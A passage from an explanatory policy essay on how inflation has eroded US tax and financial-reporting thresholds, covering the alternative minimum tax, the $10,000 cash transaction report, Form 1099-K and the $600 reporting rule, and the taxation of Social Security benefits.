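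The richest filers were less likely to face the AMT than those just below them. The top regular rate was 35 percent and the top AMT rate was 28 percent, so their regular tax was already higher unless they had large deductions. The AMT also largely kept the lower regular rate on capital gains, although tax breaks for capital gains had been a main reason for creating the minimum tax. The burden had therefore spread down the income scale and shifted away from the group the tax originally targeted.

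The AMT still served part of its original purpose. The Joint Economic Committee calculated that 3,572 people with incomes of $200,000 or more owed no regular income tax in 1998, and that the AMT made 2,105 of them pay something. The committee considered this a failure, since 1,467 still paid nothing. That was more than the 155 of the 1960s, but the number of returns above $200,000 had also grown, from 15,669 in 1967 to 2.1 million in 1998. When the committee used a threshold worth $200,000 in 1976 dollars, the number of non-payers in 1998 fell to 290. A stronger criticism is that about a million people faced the AMT in 1998 to make those 2,105 pay, although some of the others presumably used tax breaks to pay very little regular tax.

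### Yearly patches and the cost of repair

In 1999, before the AMT had reached most of the people expected to owe it, Congress passed a bill that would have phased it out between 2005 and 2007. President Clinton vetoed the bill, arguing that its tax cuts relied on projected budget surpluses and could raise interest rates.

Lawmakers passed temporary patches instead. The 2001 tax cut raised the couples' exemption from $45,000 to $49,000, but only through 2004. The Congressional Research Service lists seven more laws between 2003 and 2010 that raised it temporarily. By 2009 the exemption had reached $70,950. Two of the patches were included in urgent laws about other matters, the 2008 bank rescue and the 2009 stimulus act.

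If the 2009 patch had lapsed without a replacement, a couple already paying the AMT at 26 percent would have lost $25,950 of exemption and owed up to $6,747 more. Patches prevented such increases, but taxpayers could not rely on them when planning. Congress did not set the 2012 exemption until January 1, 2013, after the tax year had ended.

Permanent repair looked expensive because official estimates compared it with existing law, under which the patches expired and AMT revenue rose sharply. In 2002, Burman and colleagues estimated that indexing the AMT would cost $440 billion through 2012 and repealing it would cost $790 billion. If Congress extended the 2001 tax cut past its 2010 expiration, the costs would rise to $540 billion and $950 billion. Most of that revenue would have come from taxpayers who did not yet owe the AMT. They also found that by 2008, repealing the regular income tax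 would cost less than repealing the AMT, because the AMT alone would still collect most of the money.

Patching the AMT for a single year cost much less than a permanent fix. Lim and Rohaly's projections for 2010 imply a cost of about $62 billion, the difference between $102.2 billion in AMT revenue without a patch and $40.1 billion with one. Congress could therefore protect almost everyone for a year without admitting that it never meant to collect the rest of the projected revenue. Because each patch expired, that revenue stayed in official forecasts, and a permanent fix remained expensive however many patches lawmakers passed.

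Burman and colleagues proposed paying for a fix to the AMT by cancelling part of the 2001 tax cut that had not yet taken effect. Freezing the cuts in upper income tax rates and in the estate tax at their 2002 levels would have raised just enough to index the AMT, but about $300 billion too little to repeal it. The proposal would have made the trade-off between the tax cut and AMT relief explicit, since much of the projected AMT revenue came from the same tax cut.

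### Permanent indexing and the laws of 2017 and 2025

The American Taxpayer Relief Act, which Congress passed on January 1, 2013, ended the patches. It set the 2012 exemption at $78,750 for couples and $50,600 for single people, and indexed the AMT's amounts to inflation. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress's tax staff estimated this would reduce revenue by $1.816 trillion between 2013 and 2022. That is more than four times the basic estimate for indexing in 2002, but not all of the increase came from delay. The 2013 law preserved a much higher exemption, and the estimate covered a later decade with higher incomes.

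In 2013, 3.9 million taxpayers paid $27.4 billion in AMT, nearly 200 times the number of payers in 1970. Almost 97 percent of them had incomes between $75,000 and $1 million. Indexing had prevented a huge expansion but kept the tax's coverage at the level of the patch years.

The exemption Congress chose was worth more in real terms than the 1993 exemption. Consumer prices rose by about 59 percent between 1993 and 2012, which would have raised the couples' exemption from $45,000 to only about $71,500. Even with the exemption's real value restored, about eight times as many taxpayers paid the AMT in 2013 as in 1993, because real incomes had risen and Congress had cut the regular tax.

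Burman and colleagues had anticipated this in 2002. By their estimates, indexing alone would reduce the number of AMT taxpayers in 2010 by 70 percent. To cut it by 99 percent, Congress would also have to let people deduct state taxes, miscellaneous expenses and exemptions for dependents from their AMT income, and make a few other changes.

The tax law of December 2017 achieved a similar result largely by changing the regular tax. It suspended personal exemptions and miscellaneous deductions and capped the deduction for state and local taxes, so people had much less to add back in calculating the AMT. It also raised the AMT exemption and began phasing it out at much higher incomes. For couples, the phase-out began at $158,900 in 2015 and at $1,252,700 in 2025. According to Mercer Advisors' *Alternative Minimum Tax After OBBBA*, the number of AMT taxpayers fell by about 5 million, to roughly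 200,000, and has stayed fairly constant since.

These higher amounts were due to expire after 2025. According to an updated note in ThinkAdvisor's *What is the alternative minimum tax (AMT) exemption?* (2024), the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on July 4, 2025, made the larger exemption permanent, and the 2025 amounts were $137,000 for couples and $88,100 for single people. A couple below the phase-out now owes AMT only if its income, after add-backs, exceeds the exemption and its AMT bill is higher than its regular one. The family with six children and $80,000 in wages would be far below the threshold.

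The law also reduced the exemption for people with higher incomes. From 2026, the exemption begins to phase out above $1 million for couples and $500,000 for single people, falling by 50 cents for each additional dollar of income instead of 25, according to Paychex's *Key Facts & Figures* (2026). Congress had used the same starting points in 2018, so the law effectively cancelled the inflation adjustments since then.

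A couple with $1.2 million of AMT income would keep the full $137,000 exemption under the 2025 phase-out. Assuming the same exemption for simplicity, they would lose $100,000 of it under the new phase-out, which would raise their AMT calculation by $28,000. They would owe more only to the extent that the increase took that calculation above their regular tax.

In the phase-out range, each additional dollar of income now adds $1.50 to the amount subject to the AMT, because the exemption shrinks by 50 cents. At the 28 percent rate, the effective marginal rate is therefore 42 percent, up from 35 percent under the old phase-out and higher than the top regular rate of 37 percent. The 2025 law also allows larger deductions for state and local taxes under the regular tax, but the AMT does not allow them. Financial Planning's *5 key questions to calculate the new alternative minimum tax* mentions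 this among the reasons some clients may owe the AMT.

Financial Planning predicts that more households will owe the AMT in 2026, though fewer than before the 2017 law. Accounting Today's *'Stealth' tax is back* also predicts more high-income payers, but far fewer than if the 2017 provisions had expired, and reports that no one is sure exactly how large the increase will be. The best available starting point for an estimate is therefore the roughly 200,000 people who paid before the 2026 change. Most of the increase will likely be among couples with incomes above $1 million and single people with incomes above $500,000.

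## The $10,000 cash transaction report

In 1972, the Treasury issued a regulation requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the department had to require reports that would be highly useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, but it could choose the threshold. It could therefore have changed the threshold at any time since without a vote in Congress.

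Nobody recorded why the Treasury chose $10,000. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, told GAO it was unclear whether the figure was based on any formal analysis. FinCEN officials thought it might come from a 1945 regulation, which required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000 unless they judged them legitimate. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1945 and 1972, so if the Treasury did copy the older figure, the threshold had lost more than half its real value before the modern rule began.

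Without a stated reason for the $10,000 threshold, it is hard to say which people the Treasury meant to cover. But the reports can still be judged by the 1970 act's test of whether they are useful to investigators.

### What triggers a report and who can read it

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in coins and banknotes in one business day. Checks, cards and wire transfers do not count. Casinos, securities brokers and money services businesses, such as check cashers, must file too, but banks and credit unions filed about 84 percent of the reports in fiscal 2023.

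Under the 1987 aggregation rule, a bank adds up all the cash transactions it knows a person made, or had someone else make, in one day at any of its US branches. It totals deposits and withdrawals separately, and counts weekend deposits as made on the next business day. If a restaurant deposits $4,000 on Saturday night, $3,500 on Sunday and $3,000 on Monday, the bank must report deposits of $10,500. If the restaurant instead deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day, the bank has nothing to report.

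The form has 57 fields. It identifies the person who handled the cash and the person or business that owned it, with their addresses, identification numbers and account numbers. Banks are also expected to fill in optional fields such as occupation, phone number and gender if they know them. An employee who takes a shop's earnings to the bank can therefore end up in the database along with the owner. Some banks ask for these details for transactions well below the threshold, in case later deposits push the day's total above it. One large bank told GAO it starts at $500.

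In June 2023, 327 law enforcement agencies could search the reports directly, about half of them state or local. Other agencies can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search on their behalf. Financial regulators and intelligence agencies also have access, and nine federal agencies had agreements to download the data into their own systems. Investigators typically look up a suspect's name or date of birth and search every type of Bank Secrecy Act report at once. They do not need a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records.

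Banks can exempt some customers from the reports, but the exemptions cover few businesses. The simplest one is for companies listed on the major stock exchanges, which numbered about 6,000, while the reports filed in fiscal 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. Unlisted businesses can qualify if they meet certain conditions, which the bank must review every year. Large and regional banks generally told GAO that exempting a customer took more time and carried more legal risk than filing the reports.

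### Structuring

Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is a federal crime called structuring, and it carries a prison sentence of up to five years. Deposits below $10,000 are otherwise legal, but making them to avoid the report is a crime even if the money came from a legal source and the depositor has paid tax on it. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

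Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Arnolds Park, Iowa, for almost four decades. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized nearly $33,000 from her bank account because she had repeatedly deposited less than $10,000 at a time. Hinders said her mother had told her that smaller deposits saved the bank paperwork. Prosecutors had not charged her with any crime when *The New York Times* reported the case in October 2014, and the government agreed to return the money that December. In 2019, Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless it came from an illegal source or the owner had structured it to hide another crime.

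Inflation helps explain how a small restaurant came to have this problem. In 2013, $10,000 was worth about as much as $1,800 in 1972. As the threshold's real value fell, more businesses had ordinary takings close to it, and splitting a deposit for any reason could look like evasion.

Customers who split a deposit to protect their privacy can trigger a more serious report. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. If the bank suspects structuring, it must file a suspicious activity report, which includes the customer's details and a written account of the behavior. In fiscal 2023, financial institutions filed more than 575,000 such reports about suspected attempts to avoid the $10,000 threshold.

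### Why the number of reports grew

Financial institutions filed 12.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, a 62 percent increase. GAO says inflation may have contributed, but better software, the shift from cash to cards and wider exemptions in 2009 may also have affected the count.

The Pareto formula gives a rough estimate of inflation's effect. Consumer prices rose by about 69 percent over those 21 years. If cash transactions had grown with prices, an exponent of 1.5 implies that filings would have multiplied by 1.69^1.5, or about 2.2, and reached 28 million. Filings grew considerably less, which suggests that large cash transactions became rarer in real terms. The estimate assumes that the distribution of transactions had the same shape in 2002 as in 2023. If that is roughly right, inflation added more reports than the total increase shows,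 because the decline of cash offset part of its effect.

About 60 percent of the reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 named at least one business. Filers completed the form's optional industry field in only 37 percent of cases. Where they did, grocery and other food stores appeared in 8.7 million reports, restaurants and bars in 8.5 million, and gas stations in 7.5 million. Together, these everyday businesses account for up to two-fifths of the reports that recorded an industry.

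Estimates of what it costs to file these reports vary widely. FinCEN's figures from 2024 imply an average of about $3.70 per report, or $77 million for the reports filed in fiscal 2023. Several banks and credit unions told GAO that this was too low, mainly because it left out manual review, and gave figures of $10 to $81 per report. Even at $10 each, the year's reports would have cost about $209 million.

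### How much investigators use the reports

For its December 2024 study, GAO analyzed all 167.5 million reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, along with records of which ones law enforcement agencies had opened. It also surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 197 (60 percent) replied. State and local agencies were more likely to reply than federal ones, so GAO weighted the answers to correct for this.

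Agencies opened 5.4 percent of the reports through FinCEN's main search portal. That share will eventually be somewhat higher, because the newer reports had been available for less time. Of the reports filed in fiscal 2014, agencies had opened 7.6 percent by the end of fiscal 2023. The portal figure also excludes reports opened in agencies' internal systems. When GAO included most of these systems for fiscal 2023, it found that agencies opened at most 4.2 million of the decade's reports that year, or less than 3 percent.

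The number of reports opened only roughly measures how many are used. Portal users can download up to 5,000 reports at a time without reading them, and the tax agency's criminal investigators use a system that counts a report as opened whenever it loads on a page with other records. But the portal does not count information that a user reads on the search results page.

The way people search also affects which reports they open, because a report with hundreds of names turns up in more searches. Agencies opened 95 percent of reports that named more than 500 people or businesses, compared with 5 percent of those that named five or fewer. Yet investigators told GAO that very large reports were hard to interpret and likely to produce false matches.

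The agencies value the reports. An estimated 96 percent had used them since January 2021, and 91 percent called them important to investigations or prosecutions. An estimated 76 percent said a higher threshold would hurt their work, and 52 percent said a lower one would help. Only a quarter thought the threshold should change, so many of the agencies that saw benefits in lowering it were apparently content with $10,000.

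These answers come from agencies that use the data and pay little of the cost of collecting it. That is a reason to check them against the record of what agencies opened. GAO's portal data allow this, because they break the reports down by the amount of cash involved:

| Amount of cash | Reports filed, 2014–2023 | Share of all reports filed | Share of these that agencies opened | Share of all opened reports |
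|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 107.0 million | 63.9% | 5.0% | 58.5% |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | 25.4 million | 15.1% | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | 16.7 million | 10.0% | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| $50,000 to $72,880 | 6.5 million | 3.9% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Over $72,880 | 12.0 million | 7.1% | 8.5% | 11.2% |

Agencies were more likely to open reports on larger sums, but the difference was small. A threshold of $30,000 would have eliminated 79 percent of the reports filed over the decade and 74 percent of those that agencies opened. A threshold of $72,880, the 2023 equivalent of the original, would have eliminated 93 percent and 89 percent. Raising the threshold would therefore have been only slightly better than deleting the same number of reports at random. Agencies never open most reports, which shows that the system collects too much, but not that the surplus consists of the smaller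 transactions.

When GAO looked at fiscal 2023 alone and included internal systems, the gap was a little wider, with agencies opening 3.4 percent of reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. In the survey, 72 percent of agencies said reports above $50,000 were no more or less useful than smaller ones. This makes sense if investigators are looking for a person's name, address or account number, which a report on $12,000 provides just as well as one on $120,000.

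So the agencies are right that a higher threshold would remove most of the reports they now open. The damage to their investigations is less certain. An estimated 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said they could have done so with similar efficiency. The tax agency's criminal investigators, among the heaviest users, traced an average of about 35 cases a year to currency transaction reports between fiscal 2020 and 2022. Few other agencies track such results. Even so, 75 percent of agencies said that abolishing currency transaction reports and relying on suspicious activity reports would hurt them.

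Part of their case does not depend on anyone opening the reports. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals change their behavior to avoid the threshold. To avoid an automatic report, someone with $60,000 in drug money has to make several smaller deposits, which a bank may notice, or move the cash another way. With a threshold of $72,880, the same person could deposit it all at once without an automatic report. Data on how often the reports are opened cannot measure this benefit. But the original rule let criminals deposit just as much in real terms without an automatic report, and banks did not yet have to file suspicious activity reports, which Congress authorized only in 1992.

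Dropping reports on food stores, restaurants and gas stations would lose investigators less than dropping the reports on the smallest transactions. Agencies opened 3.9 percent of the reports on these businesses through the portal, compared with 5.0 percent of all reports on transactions of $10,000 to $20,000. Dropping a million reports on these businesses would therefore lose about 39,000 that agencies open, compared with about 50,000 for a million reports on the smallest transactions. Officials from three federal investigative agencies, including the tax agency's criminal investigators, supported exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk, such as well-established restaurants. The exemption would need some care, because investigators also use the reports to catch retailers that hide cash sales from the tax authorities.

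GAO recommended that FinCEN analyze which reports agencies are least likely to open, then reduce the number of unused reports by raising the threshold or widening the exemptions. Congress had already told the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but in June 2025 FinCEN wrote that it was still doing the necessary analysis. FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation, which GAO still lists as open.

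### Border orders, bills and the Treasury's plans

While that review continued, FinCEN lowered the threshold in a few places. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. When it renewed the order that September, it raised the figure to $1,000 and applied it to parts of Arizona, California and Texas. A later version was due to expire on September 2, 2026, unless FinCEN renewed it, according to the consultancy BDO.

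The border orders are temporary and apply to money services businesses. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened nearly 10 percent of the reports these businesses had filed over the previous five years, compared with less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions. That is some reason to treat these businesses differently, but it does not show that reports on sums as small as $1,000 would be equally useful.

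The House's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, like the Senate bill of October 2025, would instead raise the national threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. The Treasury would have 180 days to make the first change. The House bill would also raise some thresholds for suspicious activity reports, according to the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* (2026).

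The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. The bill then went to the full House with an amendment. The close vote suggests that it would struggle in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. Williams (2026) noted in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate* that a wider package of banking measures, which the House passed in July, faced the same hurdle.

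If the threshold were updated every five years, instead of yearly like the merger notification threshold, its real value would fall somewhat between updates. At 3 percent annual inflation, prices rise 16 percent in five years. If cash transactions kept pace with prices, then with the same exponent of 1.5, the number of reports would grow by about a quarter, and each update would reverse the increase. That growth is small compared with the effect of five decades without adjustment, and banks would not have to change their systems every year.

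The Treasury can raise the threshold without waiting for Congress. PYMNTS reported that the higher thresholds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed in September 2026 would take into account how long a bank had known a customer. Bessent presented this as a way to reduce the burden on community banks. It would also address a weakness in the current rule, because GAO's data show that the amount of cash is a poor guide to whether investigators will want a report. A long relationship with a bank may be a better sign that a restaurant's weekly deposits are legitimate. GAO did not test this, and the benefit would go mainly to established customers. Banks would still have to file reports on a new business with the same takings.

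Later that month, Senator Katie Britt of Alabama was preparing a separate bill to index bank regulatory thresholds, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026).

On November 9, 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew their plan to lower a related threshold, for keeping records of cross-border transfers, to $250. FinCEN also dropped a parallel proposal for the "travel rule," which requires institutions to pass identifying information along with a transfer. Both thresholds remain at $3,000, EconoTimes reported. The proposals would also have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency, according to Law360. The $3,000 figure dates from 1995, and inflation has since cut its real value by about half.

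## The $600 reporting threshold and Form 1099-K

Banks report large cash transactions to help investigators find crime. A much larger system, called information reporting, helps the IRS check tax returns. A payer files a form with the IRS showing what it paid someone and sends that person a copy, which makes the income harder to hide. The IRS received more than 5.4 billion of these forms in 2022, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (2024).

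IRS computers compare the forms with what taxpayers declare. One program does this before refunds go out, mainly to catch fraud. Another looks for mismatches later, and in fiscal 2023 it closed more than a million cases worth about $6.6 billion. A third uses the forms to work out what people owe if they never filed a return. A reporting threshold only determines which payments the IRS learns about from someone other than the taxpayer. People owe tax on their income whether or not anyone reports it.

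### A figure from 1954

Section 6041 of the tax code long required businesses to report payments of $600 or more in a year to one person, such as rent or a freelance designer's fees. A family that hired someone to paint its house did not have to file a form. The figure originally matched the personal exemption in the tax code of 1954, according to the law firm Covington's *House Reconciliation Bill Would Increase Thresholds for Reporting Obligations* (2025), and someone with less than $600 of income owed no income tax, so the threshold made sense. Congress later raised the exemption, which reached $2,800 by 2000, but left the reporting threshold at $600.

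Consumer prices rose about twelvefold between 1954 and 2025, so the $600 threshold would have needed to be about $7,200 in 2025 to keep its real value. Dinesen, who presents a podcast on information reporting, points out that the IRS, unlike the Treasury with its cash threshold, could not adjust the figure on its own. He adds that the threshold had moved up and down in the 1930s and 1940s.

While inflation was lowering the threshold in real terms, technology was making the forms easier to check. The Senate Finance Committee's *Identifying Numbers* (1961) recommended a bill to let the IRS use taxpayer numbers, so that its new data-processing equipment could match the forms to tax returns. A form reporting a small payment might once have just been filed away, but it could later trigger an automatic check.

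### The 2021 cut for payment platforms

In 2008, Congress created a separate rule requiring companies that handle payments between buyers and sellers to report them on Form 1099-K. Companies that process card payments for merchants must report every merchant, however small. Payment apps and online marketplaces had to report only people who received more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Payment Settlement Entities and IRS Reporting Requirements* (2022). Both conditions had to be met, so someone who received $60,000 from 150 sales stayed below the threshold.

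That left out many people who worked through platforms such as Uber. GAO reported in 2020 that $20,000 was more than many of them earned on average from any one company, and recommended that the IRS work out a better threshold. The IRS did not agree to do so. In March 2021, Congress passed the American Rescue Plan Act, which cut the threshold to $600 and dropped the minimum number of transactions, starting with payments made in 2022.

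Congress widened the reporting requirement deliberately, but the new threshold matched the $600 in section 6041, whose real value had been eroded by inflation since 1954. Adjusted for inflation, the 1954 threshold would have been about $6,000 in 2021.

The $600 threshold was a worse proxy for taxable income when applied to marketplace payments than when applied to payments a business makes directly. Under section 6041, a business reports what it pays in the course of its trade, which is usually income for the recipient. Marketplace payments can come from anyone and be for anything, including a used sofa sold at a loss. There was still a good argument for using the same number in both places, because a driver paid through an app and a contractor paid directly would then face the same rule.

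### The compliance argument

Supporters of a low threshold can point out that people report income much more accurately when a third party also reports it. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) estimates that taxpayers misreport 1 percent of income when a third party reports it and withholds tax, as employers do with wages. The share is 6 percent when the third party doesn't withhold tax, and 55 percent when there is little or no third-party reporting. Income in this last group, which includes the profits of most one-person businesses, accounted for $179 billion of the $696 billion in tax that people and firms failed to pay on time for 2022, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

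These percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and cover very different kinds of income. Sole proprietors pay tax on profit, so they can lower their tax by understating sales or overstating costs. Form 1099-K shows only gross payments, so it cannot reveal overstated costs. Sending the form to everyone in the group with the 55 percent rate would therefore probably not lower that rate to 6 percent.

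A 2021 study by Adhikari, Alm and Harris, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, provides more direct evidence. It found that when Form 1099-K reporting began, firms reported modestly higher receipts without significantly increasing their deductions. The effect was larger for smaller firms and for those selling to consumers, which gives some support to extending the rule to smaller sellers. But the study covered businesses, and many of the people whose payments fell between the old and new thresholds were not running one.

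The official revenue forecast was also modest. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the 2021 threshold cut to raise $8.4 billion over about ten years. That is roughly $840 million a year, or less than half a percent of the $179 billion.

### Who would have received the forms

The IRS first expected to receive 16 million Forms 1099-K in 2024, then raised its forecast to 44 million, according to *New IRS Data Still Vastly Underestimates the Increasing 1099-K Burden on Taxpayers* (Brady, 2023), written for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. The higher figure was about 30 million more than earlier filings, according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*. The earlier total of about 14 million included card payments, which had no threshold, so the number of forms from apps and marketplaces would have more than tripled. The number of people affected would have been smaller,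 because someone who sells on three sites can receive three forms.

Dividing the revenue forecast by the number of extra forms gives roughly $28 a year per form, though the two forecasts date from different years. An hour or two spent establishing that a form showed no taxable income could easily be worth that much.

Under a $600 threshold, many people would have received a Form 1099-K for sales on which they owed no tax. IRS guidance (2025) gives the example of a person who buys a refrigerator for $1,000 and later sells it for $700. The seller owes no tax and cannot deduct the $300 loss, but the platform would still have had to report the $700. The seller would have had to enter the amount on an extra schedule of the tax return to cancel it out. By contrast, someone who buys concert tickets for $500 and sells them for $900 owes tax on the $400 gain.

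Taxpayers could mistakenly pay too little tax or too much. The Congressional Research Service describes someone who sells used furniture at a $100 loss and claims it as a business loss, which the IRS would probably disallow. GAO found that some platform workers did not realize that the payments on the form included fees the platform had kept, so they might report more income than they had earned.

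The rule did not cover gifts or repayments between friends at any threshold, because they are not payments for goods or services. But an app could misclassify them and issue a form anyway. The IRS gives the example of a tenant who receives a form for $11,000 that a roommate sent as a share of the rent. A lower threshold would have made such errors more common, because many more users' yearly totals would have exceeded it.

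Opponents in Congress tended not to distinguish these cases. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Watchdog* (2023) objected that the IRS would scrutinize people who mow lawns or sell concert tickets and used couches. Pay for mowing lawns is taxable and so is a profit on tickets, so the objection is strongest for the couches. A better objection in the same statement was that the IRS had no plan for using the new forms, as GAO had found. If the IRS did little with the data, the benefit would come mostly from people reporting more income because they knew the IRS had a copy of the forms.

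A low threshold also gives small sellers more reason to move to payment services that do not report. Venmo files Form 1099-K, but Zelle, which also transfers money between people, maintains that the rule does not cover it because of its legal structure.

### Two delays and two interim thresholds

In December 2022, shortly before platforms would have had to prepare the first forms, the IRS delayed the $600 threshold for a year. It delayed the threshold again in November 2023 and proposed an interim one of $5,000 for 2024. In late 2024, it issued a third notice that set the threshold at $5,000 for 2024 and $2,500 for 2025. The full $600 rule would then have applied to payments made in 2026, according to *Form 1099-K Snapshot* (2024) from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

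| Year of payment | Threshold the IRS planned by late 2024 | Threshold that finally applied |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | Over $20,000 and 200 transactions | Over $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2024 | Over $5,000 | Over $5,000 when platforms filed in early 2025 |
| 2025 | Over $2,500 | Over $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2026 | Over $600 | Over $20,000 and 200 transactions |

The IRS could not show GAO how it had chosen $5,000 or whether it had considered other figures. Officials said they had not analyzed how many taxpayers each threshold would affect. They cited the commissioner's general power to administer the tax laws but did not provide their legal analysis. The National Taxpayers Union opposed the $600 threshold, but its *Victory for Taxpayers* argues that the agency had no clear legal basis for replacing a number Congress had written into the statute.

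The interim figure may still have been sensible. Some platforms told the IRS that a $5,000 threshold would capture about 97 percent of reportable payments. If so, lowering it to $600 would have produced many more forms to cover the last 3 percent of the money. The platforms wanted fewer forms and gave the IRS no data to support the claim, so it needs checking, but it is plausible because payments are usually concentrated among the largest sellers. Some members of Congress had also proposed a $5,000 threshold in a 2022 bill.

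### The reversal in July 2025

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 4, 2025, retroactively restored the threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions, as the IRS confirmed in its October 2025 guidance. The $600 threshold for platforms therefore never took effect.

The same law raised the general threshold in section 6041 from $600 to $2,000 for payments made after December 31, 2025. For years after 2026, the threshold rises with the cost-of-living formula used for income tax brackets, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §6041*. In real terms, the new threshold is worth little more than a quarter of the 1954 threshold, and indexing will keep it near that level.

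The law did not index the $20,000 threshold to inflation, which had already reduced its real value by about a third between 2008 and 2025 and will keep reducing it. The law also abandoned the idea of treating the two kinds of work alike. A business must now report $2,500 paid directly to a contractor, while a marketplace need not report $19,000 paid to a seller.

The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) estimated that restoring the platform threshold would reduce revenue by $8.9 billion through 2034, and that raising the general threshold would reduce it by another $4.2 billion. As with the alternative minimum tax, the platform estimate counted revenue the government had not yet collected as a loss, since the IRS had never enforced the $600 rule for platforms.

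Congress had retreated from wider reporting before. In 2010 it expanded section 6041 to cover more business payments, but soon repealed the expansion because small businesses protested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *1099 Information Reporting Requirements and Penalties*. The 2021 cut remained in the statute for a little over four years. Inflation, meanwhile, had extended the original $600 rule to payments that were smaller and smaller in real terms for seven decades before Congress raised the threshold.

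### The rules in 2026

The forms that platforms sent in early 2026, for payments made in 2025, followed the restored threshold, according to Kiplinger's *Another IRS 1099-K Threshold Rule Change to Know for Tax Season*. Some people below the threshold could still receive a form, because states can set lower thresholds, platforms can choose to report smaller amounts, and platforms must file if they have withheld tax from a user, for example because the user gave no valid taxpayer number.

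Businesses will file their first full set of forms under the $2,000 threshold in early 2027. Sahadi reports in *Two tax reporting changes on tap for businesses, freelancers and payment apps* that a vice president at Sovos, which sells tax compliance software, expected some small businesses to file up to 30 percent fewer forms. Freelancers will also have fewer records from clients to use when preparing their tax returns.

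There seems to be no public count yet of the Forms 1099-K filed in 2026, and the effect on compliance is even harder to measure. The IRS has delayed its next estimate of unpaid tax, so the figures for 2022 were still the latest in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). Even a new estimate might not show whether a change in reporting rules has affected compliance, because the IRS generally assumes in its recent projections that people report their income as accurately as they did in 2014 to 2016.

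## Taxes on Social Security benefits and investment income

In 1983 Congress set income thresholds below which retirees would pay no tax on their Social Security benefits. It chose not to index the thresholds to inflation, so that more people would pay over time. Congress also let inflation erode the $600 reporting threshold, but without saying that it intended to.

Until then, benefits had been tax-free under Treasury rulings from 1938 and 1941, which treated them as a kind of gift. In 1979 an advisory council called this a mistake, because people earn Social Security by working, as they earn a private pension. It proposed taxing half of everyone's benefits, with no income threshold. The idea was so unpopular that in 1981 the Senate voted 98 to 0 against taxing benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2020).

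By early 1983, Social Security's main trust fund, the account that pays pensions, was within months of running out of money. A bipartisan commission chaired by Alan Greenspan revived the tax but limited it to people with other income above $20,000, or $25,000 for couples. The commission expected about 10 percent of beneficiaries to pay, according to the Social Security Administration's *Taxation of Social Security Benefits*. Congress adopted the plan that March but raised the thresholds to $25,000 and $32,000, because it also counted half of a person's benefits as income.

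### How much of a benefit is taxable

The calculation starts with combined income, which is a household's adjusted gross income from other sources plus any tax-exempt interest and half of its Social Security benefits. Under the 1983 law, a couple with benefits B and combined income C above $32,000 had to add to its taxable income the smaller of

0.5 × B and 0.5 × (C − $32,000).

In 1993 Congress added a second tier. Once a couple's combined income passes $44,000 ($34,000 for a single person), each further dollar makes another 85 cents of benefits taxable, until 85 percent of all benefits are taxable. The couple pays its ordinary tax rate on the taxable share, so at a rate of 12 percent, the tax takes at most about 10 percent of the benefits.

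President Clinton had proposed applying the 85 percent share to everyone above the 1983 thresholds. Congress set higher thresholds, which limited the tax increase to 10.6 percent of beneficiaries, all of whom were already subject to the tax. The extra revenue goes to the hospital fund of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. The rest of the revenue from taxing benefits goes to Social Security.

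Consumer prices rose about 3.1-fold between 1984 and 2025. The table follows a retired couple with the same real income in both years:

| | 1984 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pension and other taxable income | $15,000 | $46,500 |
| Social Security benefits | $10,000 | $31,000 |
| Combined income | $20,000 | $62,000 |
| First threshold | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Second threshold | None | $44,000 |
| Taxable benefits | $0 | $21,300 |
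| Share of benefits taxable | 0% | 69% |

In 1984 the couple's combined income was $12,000 below the first threshold. In 2025 it is $18,000 above the second. That makes $21,300 of the couple's benefits taxable, $15,300 from the income above the second threshold and $6,000 from the income between the two. If the couple's income had risen exactly with prices, it would have crossed the first threshold around 1999 and the second around 2012.

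Under the 1983 rules alone, $15,000 of the couple's benefits would be taxable in 2025, so the second tier adds the other $6,300. If Congress had indexed the first threshold to prices, it would now be about $99,000, and none of the couple's benefits would be taxable.

### The decision not to index

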